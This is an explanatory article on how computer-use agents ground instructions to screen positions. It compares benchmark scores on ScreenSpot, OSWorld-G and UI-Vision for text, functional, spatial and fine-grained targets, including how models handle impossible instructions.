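# Why computer-use agents find named text more easily than they place a cursor: functional, spatial and fine-grained screen grounding

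## How an agent turns an instruction into a click, and how the click is scored

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, using mouse and keyboard actions. Given a written task, such as renaming a file or adding a column to a spreadsheet, the agent looks at a screenshot, chooses where to click, drag or type, and repeats this until it finishes. Part of this skill is grounding, which means turning an instruction and a screenshot into the screen position, or pair of positions, where the agent should act. An agent that plans a task correctly still fails if it clicks the button next to the right one.

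In tests of grounding alone, agents do best when the instruction names text visible on the screen. They do worse when it describes the target by its position or calls for a precise action, such as placing a cursor between two letters.

### One step of an agent

An agent works in a loop. Software sends a model a screenshot, the task and, usually, a record of earlier steps. The model returns an action, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, write step t as a function that takes an observation Oₜ (the pixels of the screen), the user's instruction I and perhaps some history, and outputs an action aₜ. The action has a kind, such as click or type, and parameters, which for a mouse action are usually a point (x, y) or a box (x, y, w, h). Grounding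 is the narrower mapping within that step from an instruction for that single step, Iₜ, and the observation Oₜ to the executable action.

The planner is the model, or part of a model, that turns the overall instruction I into Iₜ, the next step in words. For example, "send this report to Maria as a PDF" doesn't identify a place on the screen, so the planner first has to turn it into a step such as "click the File menu". The grounder then finds that place on the screen.

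Some systems use one model for both planning and grounding. Each model in UI-TARS, a family that ByteDance trained to operate screens, takes a screenshot and outputs an action. Other systems use a separate model for each job. Xie, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, as a planner that wrote one low-level instruction per step, and their own specialist grounder, JEDI, turned each instruction into coordinates. Separate models are also useful in experiments, because a researcher can swap the grounder and keep the planner fixed. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared six grounders this way under one GPT-4o planner, so differences in task success came from the grounder alone.

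Many earlier agents picked an element from a web page's underlying code instead of pointing to a place on the screen. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *SeeClick* that this approach falls short because desktop and iPhone programs often expose no such code, the code is long where it does exist, and it leaves out layout and icons. Their agent therefore works from screenshots.

### From pixels to a pair of numbers

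Computer-use agents use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate text. The model cuts a screenshot into small square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and often merges neighbouring patches. The results, called visual tokens, enter a language model alongside the words of the instruction. The language model's layers combine the two, so the word "Save" in the instruction can affect how much weight a patch showing a button receives. The model then generates its answer piece by piece, as it would any other text.

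The grounding model in *GroundAnything* (2026), which has about 4.8 billion parameters, is a typical example. It accepts at most 4,096 image patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, for a maximum of 1,024 tokens. A common desktop screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, so if the software shrinks the whole screen to fit, each token covers 2,025 of the original pixels, a square of 45 by 45. That is large for an interface. Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Seg2Click* that the area behind one token may include the target, the controls next to it and the background.

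Models also differ in how they write a position. Some earlier systems divided the image into 1,000 bins and added a special token for each bin to the model's vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues instead trained their model to write ordinary digits, as in "click (0.49, 0.40)". Both methods are still used; *GroundAnything* has a dedicated token for every value from 0 to 999. When a model writes ordinary digits, an error in an earlier digit moves the click further. On a scale of 0 to 1000, a wrong hundreds digit moves it by at least a tenth of the screen, while a last digit that is off by one moves it by a thousandth.

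The scale in which a model states positions is its coordinate frame. In "click (0.49, 0.40)" the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) uses a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction. Other models state pixels, sometimes those of the shrunken copy. The surrounding software has to convert the answer back to real pixels, and for a 0-to-1000 grid on a screen of width W and height H the conversion is:

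x in pixels = x on the grid × W / 1000, and y in pixels = y on the grid × H / 1000.

A correct answer produces a misplaced click if the software reads the coordinates in a different frame from the one the model used. Suppose a model answers (960, 540) in pixels, the centre of a 1920 by 1080 screen, and the software treats the numbers as grid values. The click lands at about (1843, 583), near the right edge. The grid also limits precision, since neighbouring values are 1.92 pixels apart on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 5.12 pixels apart on one 5,120 pixels wide.

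### Four instructions for one window

An invented example shows what different instructions require of an agent. A text editor fills a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. A strip below the text holds two buttons, "Save" on the left and "Cancel" on the right, each 88 pixels wide and 32 high. The document contains the word "agreement" in body type.

| Instruction | Target | Size in pixels | Ability it tests |
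|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Save" | "Save" button | 88 × 32 | Text matching: finding wording that the instruction contains |
| Click the control that stores the file | "Save" button | 88 × 32 | Following a functional instruction: connecting a purpose with a control |
| Click the button left of "Cancel" | "Save" button | 88 × 32 | Following a spatial instruction: finding a reference point and moving from it |
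| Place the caret between the "g" and the "r" in "agreement" | Gap between two letters | about 8 × 20 | Fine-grained manipulation: acting on a very small or narrow target |

Three of these instructions have exactly the same target, so if a model succeeds with one wording and fails with another, the size of the button cannot be the reason. "Click the control that stores the file" shares no word with the button, so the model has to connect storing a file with saving. If the button were a floppy-disk icon with no label, this would be a case of element recognition, which means finding a target by its appearance or purpose. "Click the button left of 'Cancel'" contains a word from the screen, but that word marks the wrong place to click, so a model that only matches text will click "Cancel".

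The caret is the text insertion point, which sits between two characters. Its blinking line is a pixel or two wide, but editors move it to the letter boundary nearest the click, so a click anywhere from the middle of the "g" to the middle of the "r" works, a range of about 8 pixels. A click on the centre of "agreement" puts the caret several letters too far to the right, so the agent has to do more than find the word. The target has about one eighteenth of the area of the "Save" button and about one twelfth of the 45 by 45 pixel area that a single token represents.

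### Point-in-box scoring

To score such a task, an annotator draws a rectangle, the target box, around the correct place to act. Let its top left corner be (x₁, y₁) and its bottom right corner (x₂, y₂). Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *GroundGUI*, write the rule for a predicted point (x, y) in this form:

score(x, y) = 1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, and 0 otherwise.

If the software cannot extract a point from an answer, the answer scores 0. If a model outputs a box, testers usually take its centre as the click. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of all items for which its click falls inside the target's box.

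Suppose the "Save" button runs from (1300, 860) to (1388, 892). A model answers (700, 811) on a 0-to-1000 grid, which converts to (1344, 876), the centre of the button, and scores 1. An answer of (725, 811) converts to (1392, 876), four pixels past the button's right edge, in the blank space between the two buttons. It scores 0, the same as a click in the opposite corner of the screen. The rule is much stricter on small targets in practice, because 45 of the grid's horizontal values fall inside the "Save" button and about four fall inside the gap between the "g" and the "r".

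Once the boxes exist, the rule can be applied without a human judge, and developers also use it as the reward when they train grounders by trial and error. It sometimes rejects a click that would have worked, such as one on the label beside a checkbox. Other rules can be far looser. Some collections of recorded agent steps come without boxes, and for these *OS-ATLAS* counts a click as correct if its distance from the recorded position is within 14% of the screen's width. On the example screen that is 269 pixels, enough to accept a click on "Cancel" as a click on "Save", so scores under the two rules are not comparable.

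### ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro

Cheng and colleagues published the first widely used test, ScreenSpot, together with their SeeClick model in 2024. The test has more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites, with over 1,200 instructions, and it separates text targets from icons and widgets. On desktop screens, SeeClick hit 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of the icons and widgets. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, averaged 16.2% over the whole test.

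The *OS-ATLAS* team found faults in ScreenSpot while reviewing their model's errors. Some instructions referred to things missing from the screenshot, some had several valid answers, and some boxes were in the wrong place. The team changed 144 of the 1,272 questions, about 11%, and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2.

Scores on that version are now close to the maximum. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest open grounders they tested score 93 to 96%. Across 29 recent papers they reviewed, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points. The difference between text and icon targets has narrowed too. On desktop screens, GroundGUI-8B, the grounder that Xie, Tian and colleagues trained, hits 99.5% of text targets and 92.1% of icons.

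*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. People with at least five years' experience of software such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB recorded its 1,581 tasks as they worked, each with its own screenshot. The screens measure up to 5120 by 2880 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026). The average target takes up 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, those averages would be squares about 38 and 204 pixels wide. GPT-4o, the planner in the separated systems above, hit 0.8% of the targets, which helps explain why its users paired it with a specialist grounder.

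Li and colleagues kept the split between text and icons but counted a target as an icon only if it had no text label at all. The category depends on the target, regardless of how the instruction is worded, so "click the control that stores the file" would count as a text item if the button is labelled "Save". High accuracy on text targets is good evidence of text matching, but it can also reflect an ability to work out what a control does.

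| Model | Text targets | Icon targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B (2024) | 28.1% | 4.0% | 18.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B (2025) | 50.9% | 17.5% | 38.1% |
| GroundGUI-8B (2026) | 77.9% | 41.4% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 96.2% | 88.2% | 93.2% |

The OS-Atlas figures come from Li and colleagues, and the UI-TARS figures come from Xie, Deng and colleagues. For GroundGUI-8B and GPT-6 Astra, the text and icon figures are averages over the benchmark's six software categories, weighted by the number of targets in each.

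OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model, in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table uses the separate measurement in *GroundAnything*, which agrees to within half a point and breaks the result down by target type. Models built specially for screens score well below Astra. The best of them in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), UI-Venus-2-27B, reaches 79.1%.

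UI-TARS-72B was 33 points more accurate on text than on icons, while GPT-6 Astra is only 8 points more accurate. But the relative gap in miss rates has grown. UI-TARS-72B missed icons 1.7 times as often as text, and GPT-6 Astra misses them about three times as often (71 of 604 icons, against 37 of 977 text targets). Both kinds of error are now rare for the best model, but errors on text have fallen faster. GPT-6 Astra does less well on OSWorld-G, a benchmark with ordinary screen sizes whose tasks include placing a caret. *GroundingPI* (2026) lists it at 86.7% there and 97.9% on ScreenSpot-v2.

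## OSWorld-G: text, icons, layout and fine manipulation compared

The ScreenSpot tests separate text targets from icons, but they have no category for layout or for precise actions such as placing a caret. In May 2025 Xie and colleagues, who also trained the JEDI grounder, released OSWorld-G, a test with 564 examples in five categories, including both of these. The team wanted more demanding instructions than ScreenSpot's short descriptions. They also wanted screens of ordinary size, because part of ScreenSpot-Pro's difficulty comes from resolutions that few people use.

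### Examples built around agents' mistakes

The screenshots come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out whole tasks in desktop software such as LibreOffice and Chrome. Xie and colleagues sampled the screenshots from earlier models' attempts at those tasks, on screens 720 or 1080 pixels high. They also collected cases where leading models had clicked in the wrong place, and sorted these by the ability each required.

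Annotators who knew the software well used these failures as a guide. For each example, they wrote an instruction meant to have one correct target, drew a box around it and tested the action in the real program, especially when in doubt. The team then checked the annotations over several rounds and used strong models' predictions to help settle disagreements. Each example took about half an hour, and the whole set took about 280 hours.

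Because the examples are based on known failures, a model's score on OSWorld-G is probably lower than its click accuracy in ordinary use. The differences between categories are more informative than the overall score.

Each example also has tags for the types of interface element a model must handle to solve it. There are 32 types, and an example's types determine its category.

| Category | Examples | Some of its element types | An instruction from the test |
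|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 268 | Label | "Select 'As Attachment'" |
| Element recognition | 337 | Icon, image, button | "Click on Ellipse icon" |
| Layout understanding | 252 | Tab, toolbar, menu bar, dialog, sidebar | "Close the top notification bar" |
| Fine-grained manipulation | 154 | Slider, checkbox, table, text field | "Select the place between the word 'person' and the number '1'" |
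| Refusal | 54 | None | Click the email address of Cindy Williams, who is not on the screen (paraphrased) |

The fine-grained manipulation category in OSWorld-G includes both caret placement and search bars, which can be several hundred pixels wide. A model's score therefore averages its results on narrow targets and some fairly large ones, and its accuracy on caret placement alone could be lower.

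Layout understanding covers targets that belong to a particular panel, menu or bar. Following a spatial instruction, such as "click the button left of 'Cancel'", is different. OSWorld-G includes such instructions but has no separate category for them.

### Scores by category

The table below shows six of the 13 models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2025. Besides UI-TARS-72B and JEDI-7B, it includes OpenAI's 2025 computer-use agent Operator and three general models: ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

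| Model (2025 scores) | Overall | Text matching | Layout understanding | Element recognition | Fine-grained manipulation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | 62.9% | 73.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 47.0% | 18.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 57.1% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 60.6% | 45.6% | 0.0% |
| JEDI-7B | 54.1% | 65.9% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.5% | 63.2% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
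| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.2% | 59.8% | 49.0% | 45.5% | 33.6% | 38.9% |
| Operator | 40.6% | 51.3% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 31.5% | 0.0% |

Among the four categories that have a target to hit, all 13 models score highest on text matching and lowest on fine-grained manipulation. The gap between the two runs from 19.0 points for JEDI-7B to 28.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It varies surprisingly little with overall score, which ranges from 27.3% to 62.9%. The relative gap is smaller for the better models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest, was three times as accurate on text as on fine manipulation (41.4% against 13.4%), while Seed1.5-VL, the strongest, was about 1.6 times as accurate.

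Layout understanding scored above element recognition for all 13 models, by between 0.8 and 9.2 points. Published tables of these results list element recognition before layout, so the scores don't fall steadily in the order listed. One plausible reason for the higher layout scores is that tabs, menus and dialogs usually contain words, while many icons don't. A later model in the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) also scored higher on layout than on element recognition.

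At least one model is an exception to the general pattern. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) lists GTA1-7B, another specialist grounder, at 42.1% on text matching and 56.1% on fine-grained manipulation. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) gives much higher figures for the same model in all four categories, so its true scores are uncertain, but text matching is the lowest of the four in both tables.

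In some of the errors Xie and colleagues describe, the model followed the wrong words on the screen. When told to add a sheet with the button to the left of "Sheet1", Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked "Sheet1" itself. JEDI-7B got that one right but failed on "Align the text to the center". The word "center" appeared twice, in white for an active option and in grey for an inactive one, and JEDI-7B clicked the grey one. It also went to a site's cookie preferences when told to accept them. The team chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are.

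### Overlapping labels, sampling error and faulty boxes

The category counts add up to 1,065, almost twice the number of examples, because one example can have several labels. Apart from the 54 impossible instructions, there are 510 examples with 1,011 labels, or about two each. The caret instruction in the first table, for instance, requires a model to read the text to find the place between "person" and "1", and then hit a narrow gap. If such an example is labelled for both text and fine manipulation, a model that finds the words but misses the gap loses a point in both categories.

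The scores also depend on which examples happened to be in the test. Suppose a model has accuracy p₁ on n₁ examples in one category and p₂ on n₂ different examples in another. A rough 95% margin of error for the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Of the 13 models, JEDI-7B has the smallest gap between text and fine-grained examples. It hit 65.9% of the 268 text examples and 46.9% of the 154 fine-grained ones, a gap of 19.0 points. The margin of error is 9.7 points, so even this gap is well above zero.

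The formula assumes that the two categories share no examples. Any shared examples move both averages in the same direction, so the gap varies less and the true margin of error is smaller. With 60 shared examples, for instance, it would be about 8 points. Shared examples also pull the two averages together, so if they are of middling difficulty, the gap between examples that test only text matching and those that test only fine manipulation is wider than 19 points. Xie and colleagues give only the totals for each category, so the exact correction is unknown, but it would strengthen the case for a real gap.

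Layout's lead over element recognition is much less certain. For JEDI-7B it is 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That margin allows for overlap between the two categories: they have 589 labels in total, but only 510 examples have a target, so at least 79 examples have both labels. Agreement among 13 models doesn't establish the lead either, because they all answered the same examples and some are closely related (JEDI, for example, is a further-trained Qwen2.5-VL). The evidence supports the claim that layout was no harder than element recognition on this test, but not that it is easier in general.

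Errors in the target boxes could matter more than chance. In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited samples from several benchmarks and found faults in 14.2% of the OSWorld-G annotations. In 9.2% the box was badly placed (the misaligned part exceeded about 40% of the element's area), and in another 2.6% the instruction fitted more than one element. They found fault rates of 4.6% for ScreenSpot-Pro and 2.6% for their own benchmark. They had an interest in finding faults in rival tests, although they describe the comparison as blind.

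By a rough calculation, JEDI-7B would need about 29 more correct answers on fine-grained examples to match its accuracy on text. If faulty boxes are spread evenly across the test, only about 14 of the 154 fine-grained examples have one. Faulty boxes could explain the whole gap only if more than half of those in the test were in this category and each had caused a correct click to be marked wrong. Fine-grained examples probably do have more than their share, since an error of a few pixels covers a large part of a small target, so annotation errors may well have widened the gap without creating it.

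Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between categories for one model. Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reran several of the same models in *MEGA-GUI*. UI-TARS-72B scored 55.7%, close to its original 57.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45.2% to 28.2% and Operator from 40.6% to 32.3%. The prompt and the handling of coordinates can differ between runs, and either could change a general model's score substantially.

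Xie and colleagues report no human score for OSWorld-G, and perhaps one in seven annotations is faulty, so it is hard to know what score a flawless agent would get. The benchmark also covers a narrow range of software, with eight applications by Zhou and colleagues' count, compared with 23 in ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Instructions that need no software knowledge

An agent can miss a target because it fails to identify what the instruction refers to, or because it identifies the target but clicks in the wrong place. "Open the filter function for search settings" is hard for the first reason, because the model has to connect filtering with a funnel icon. Xie and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by rewriting every instruction for someone with almost no experience of graphical interfaces. Their new version of this instruction describes the same target as the button with "an icon of a funnel"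 to the right of the "search settings" bar, so the model no longer has to make that connection.

The team then tested six models on both versions.

| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.5% | 59.0% | 12.5 |
| JEDI-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 10.1 |
| JEDI-7B | 54.1% | 63.8% | 9.7 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 57.1% | 63.7% | 6.6 |
| Operator | 51.8% | 57.5% | 5.7 |
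| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 |

All six did better with the rewritten instructions. Operator's gain is the least reliable because its starting score is 51.8% here but 40.6% in the team's main results, and the team does not explain the difference.

Missing knowledge seems to account for a minority of the errors. With the original instructions, UI-TARS-72B hit about 322 of the 510 targets and missed 188. Rewriting the instructions gave it about 37 more correct answers, a fifth of its misses, assuming it still refused nothing. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which gained the most, the share is a little over a quarter.

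A model can still misread the screen or confuse two similar controls, and some of the boxes are wrong, so the remaining errors are not all failures of precision. Xie and colleagues give only overall scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the rewriting narrowed the gap between text matching and fine-grained manipulation. It probably made little difference for carets, since "place the caret between these two letters" already requires almost no software knowledge.

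The gain from rewriting the instructions may also overstate the effect of knowledge. The new funnel instruction describes the icon but also gives its location, next to a bar with a known name. The location could help even a model that could already recognize the icon, so part of the gain could come from that extra clue.

UI-TARS-72B was 3.0 points ahead of JEDI-7B on the original instructions and level with it on the rewritten ones. Xie and colleagues also infer from this that a small model can be good enough at grounding, and that the larger model's remaining advantage is background knowledge. They may be right, but a 3-point lead on 564 examples could have arisen by chance. JEDI's training data also included screenshots from agent runs in OSWorld, which may have made the test's screens more familiar to it. Model size is also a poor predictor of how much the rewritten instructions help,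 since Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained more from them than either JEDI model.

An experiment by Kwak and colleagues further supports the view that wording matters a great deal on this test. They started with UI-TARS-72B and added a procedure that zooms in on the relevant part of the screen, then enlarged that part threefold, and finally had GPT-4o look at it and rewrite the instruction. For example, GPT-4o might turn "Share this" into a request for the blue "Share" button in the top right toolbar.

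| Aid added | Gain on OSWorld-G | Gain on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in | 2.2 points | 28.5 points |
| Enlarging the image | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Rewriting the instruction | 9.6 points | 5.2 points |

Zooming produced about four fifths of the improvement on the very large screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, while rewriting produced about three quarters of it on OSWorld-G. Screen resolution was evidently not the main obstacle on OSWorld-G, at least for this model. The comparison is limited, though, because GPT-4o saw the screen and had already partly located the target by describing the button's colour and position.

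Researchers now also use the rewritten instructions as a separate benchmark, OSWorld-G-Refine. *BiGrounder* reports detailed results on it and four other grounding tests. Scores tend to be higher on OSWorld-G-Refine than on the original OSWorld-G, so readers can learn little by comparing models tested on different versions.

### Impossible instructions

In the last 54 examples, the requested item isn't on the screen. A contact may be missing from the list, or the instruction may be to open Firefox when there is no Firefox icon. These examples have no target box, so every click is wrong and the model should decline to act.

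Eight of the 13 models never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, correctly refusing 21 of 54 times (38.9%), though with so few examples the margin of error is about 13 points. JEDI-7B refused 4 times, although Xie and colleagues had trained it on refusal examples, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. These examples may have been too easy to be useful, since noticing that a whole screen is irrelevant takes much less care than noticing that one name is missing from it.

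A model can score zero on refusal even if it notices that an instruction is impossible, because some grounders learn to return a position every time and may have no established way to say that there isn't one. In their own benchmark, Zhou and colleagues tell the model to answer [-1, -1] if the task is infeasible. They also make the impossible instructions harder to spot by changing a detail in a valid one, such as the element's wording, position or appearance. Other researchers have given refusal less attention. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* leaves the refusal score blank for several models, and the specialist grounders introduced in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* all score zero.

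A model that never refuses can't score above 90.4% overall, even if it hits every target, because the impossible examples make up 9.6% of the test.

A grounder that always returns a position can turn a wrong instruction into a real action. Suppose a planner's instruction is to click "Keep a copy", but the dialog offers only "Delete" and "Cancel". The grounder will still choose a point on the screen, and that point may be on "Delete". One reason Xie and colleagues give for testing refusal is that the agent could reach a state it can't undo. A refusal would also alert the planner to its mistake before anything had changed.

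*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of infeasible instruction. An instruction may contradict itself, such as a request to save a file by clicking the delete button, or it may conflict with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. In both cases the paper treats stopping as correct and a substitute action as an error. The examples Xie's team describes are conflicts with the screen, which a planner working only from its own expectations could easily miss.

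Whole tasks can also be impossible. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of the 361 tasks in OSWorld are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the requested feature, and the agent is supposed to report this. A planner may catch these cases even if its grounder never refuses. It is less able to catch a single wrong step in an otherwise possible task, because the grounder has to look for the target.

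An agent that refused every instruction would score 100% in this category but complete nothing. Kwak and colleagues therefore treat feasibility as a separate check, which should catch impossible instructions while rejecting few valid ones. When impossible steps are rare, even a low rate of false rejections matters. If one step in 100 is impossible and the check wrongly rejects 5% of the others, it will stop about five valid steps for every impossible one. The agent can often retry a wrongly rejected step, but a click on "Delete" may be permanent, so the strictest checks make most sense before actions that the agent can't reverse.

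## UI-Vision: naming an element, describing its function, describing its position

*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) scores spatial instructions separately, which OSWorld-G does not. The UI-Vision benchmark covers 83 open-source desktop programs, including Firefox, LibreOffice, Blender and FreeCAD.

### Recorded tasks and labelled screens

The team worked with 70 annotators from the data company Turing. For each program, the annotators made up five to seven tasks, such as renaming a folder or adding subtitles to a video, and recorded themselves completing each one. They then took the screenshot from just before each action, drew a box around every interface element in it and gave each box a short label. A screenshot has 71 boxes on average and measures about 1851 by 1034 pixels, according to *FocusUI* (2026).

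Nayak and colleagues turned the 450 recordings into three tests. In element grounding, the model has to click a single control. In layout grounding, it has to draw a box around a whole region, such as a menu bar. In action prediction, it is given a task and the steps so far, and has to choose the next action.

Element grounding uses point-in-box scoring and has three types of instruction.

| Type | Instructions | Example | Program |
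|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,772 | "crop tool" | GIMP |
| Functional | 1,772 | "Create a new Java package" | Eclipse |
| Spatial | 1,935 | Find the closest element to the right of "Image Frame" (paraphrased) | Scribus |

A basic instruction is the annotator's label. To write the functional instructions, the team gave GPT-4o each label and a screenshot with the target outlined, and asked it to describe what the control does without copying the label. The basic and functional instructions therefore have the same targets. Human reviewers checked GPT-4o's descriptions.

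The spatial instructions have their own targets. A script started from a labelled element, chose the nearest box above, below, left or right of it as the target, and dropped cases where that box was too far away.

Basic instructions test icon recognition as well as text matching. GIMP's crop tool, for example, is an icon in a toolbox, so a model usually has to recognize the picture. The UI-Vision team favoured small targets and used four strong models to find difficult ones, so the scores are much lower than an agent's click accuracy in ordinary use.

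### The 2025 scores

| Model | Basic | Functional | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 31.4% | 30.5% | 14.7% |
| UGround-v1-72B | 27.9% | 26.7% | 14.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 20.1% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

For the specialist grounders in this table, functional instructions were about as easy as basic ones. UI-TARS-72B scored 0.9 points lower on the functional ones, which could be chance, and UI-TARS-7B scored 4.2 points higher.

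This doesn't mean that working out a control's purpose is as easy as reading its name, because the basic and functional instructions overlap. Many basic labels, such as "crop tool", already describe a purpose, and some functional instructions include a name that is on the screen. For example, "Open the DoxyBlocks plugin menu" refers to a menu called DoxyBlocks.

Finding an element by name or by function also seems to depend on knowing the software. Nayak and colleagues compared common programs, such as VSCode, with rarer ones, such as FreeCAD and QGIS. On the rarer programs, UI-TARS-72B's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 20.8% with basic instructions, which name the element, and from 33.7% to 18.5% with functional ones. The similar drops suggest that a model needs much the same knowledge to match an icon to the name "crop tool" as to match it to a description of cropping.

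Accuracy is roughly half as high with spatial instructions as with basic ones. For UI-TARS-72B, the gap is 16.7 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The two sets have different targets, so part of the gap could come from the spatial set having more targets from crowded creative programs and fewer from media players. But if the basic set had the same mix of software as the spatial set, UI-TARS-72B would still score about 30.1% on it, so the mix explains little more than one point of the gap. Differences in target size could explain some of the rest. A cleaner experiment would keep the target fixed and change only the instruction.

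### Two steps in a spatial instruction

If a model never hits the target of a spatial instruction by luck, it has to get both steps right, so its accuracy is a product:

spatial accuracy = P(finds the reference) × P(reaches the right neighbour, given the reference)

Suppose the references are as hard to find as the basic targets. UI-TARS-72B then has a 0.314 probability of finding the reference and, once it has found it, a probability of 0.147 / 0.314, or about 0.47, of choosing the right neighbour. Out of 100 spatial instructions, it would fail to find the reference in about 69 and find it but choose the wrong neighbour in about 17. On these assumptions, most of its spatial errors are ordinary failures to find a named element.

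That extra step seems to require a separate ability, because models that are better at finding elements by name or function can be worse at it. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* lists Phi-Ground, another specialist grounder, at 36.8% on basic instructions and 37.1% on functional ones, well ahead of UI-TARS-72B. On spatial instructions it scores only 7.6%, about half of UI-TARS-72B's 14.7%. The smallest MAI-UI model, with 2 billion parameters, also leads UI-TARS-72B on basic (41.0%) and functional (41.2%) instructions but trails it on spatial ones (10.4%).

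The form of the instructions may also affect the scores. The basic ones are bare labels, most functional ones are commands, and the spatial ones are questions, such as "What is directly above the 'Exit' button?" In the same report, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general model from Alibaba, hits 19.2% of targets with functional instructions and 0.0% of the same targets with basic ones. A score of zero on 1,772 targets suggests that the model often failed to return a usable position when it wasn't given a command. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B scores 25.0% on basic instructions and 1.2% on spatial ones, possibly for a similar reason. Instruction form is less likely to explain the results of specialist grounders, which are trained to return a position.

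### Scores since 2025

| Model | Basic | Functional | Spatial | Basic minus spatial | Spatial as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B (early 2025) | 31.4% | 30.5% | 14.7% | 16.7 points | 47% |
| UI-Venus-72B (August 2025) | 45.6% | 42.3% | 23.7% | 21.9 points | 52% |
| MAI-UI-32B (December 2025) | 59.1% | 57.1% | 26.9% | 32.2 points | 46% |
| MAI-UI-32B with zooming | 58.7% | 56.8% | 33.6% | 25.1 points | 57% |
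| GroundGUI-8B (October 2026) | 46.3% | 43.5% | 26.3% | 20.0 points | 57% |
| BiGrounder-4B (November 2026) | 55.9% | 52.8% | 32.3% | 23.6 points | 58% |

The figures for UI-Venus-72B and MAI-UI-32B come from the *MAI-UI Technical Report*. Xie, Tian and colleagues report the figures for GroundGUI-8B, and Shi and colleagues report those for BiGrounder-4B.

The gap in accuracy between basic and spatial instructions has grown from 16.7 points for UI-TARS-72B to at least 20 for every later model in the table. It has shrunk a little relative to basic accuracy, since the best recent models are 57 or 58% as accurate on spatial instructions as on basic ones, up from 47% for UI-TARS-72B. MAI-UI-32B reaches that level only when it makes a second pass on an enlarged view of the area around its first prediction. The second pass adds 6.7 points on spatial instructions and nothing on basic or functional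 ones.

The improvement in the ratio of spatial to basic accuracy is clearer among models of similar size. The ratio rose from 42% for UI-TARS-7B to 57% for GroundGUI-8B, though progress between the two was uneven. The system in *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which is based on a 7-billion-parameter model and narrows its focus over several looks, scored 32.1% on basic instructions and 9.1% on spatial ones, a ratio of 28%. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) reports 35.0% and 12.1% for GUI-Cursor, another recent grounder, a ratio of 35%.

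Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. The same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (a later version of UI-TARS-7B), averages 18.1% in *GUI-Spotlight*, 20.8% in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* and 22.3% in the *MAI-UI Technical Report*.

Some of the 2026 gains could also come from training on screens similar to those in the test. Xie, Tian and colleagues point out that GroundCUA, which GroundGUI and BiGrounder both trained on, contains many images from UI-Vision. They removed screenshots identical to those in the test, but similar ones from the same programs may remain. The effect can't be large for GroundGUI, which averaged 34.3% before training on any GroundCUA data and 38.3% afterwards, and some of those four points probably come from the training method. BiGrounder used far more of GroundCUA, about 441,000 examples, so its scores are harder to interpret.

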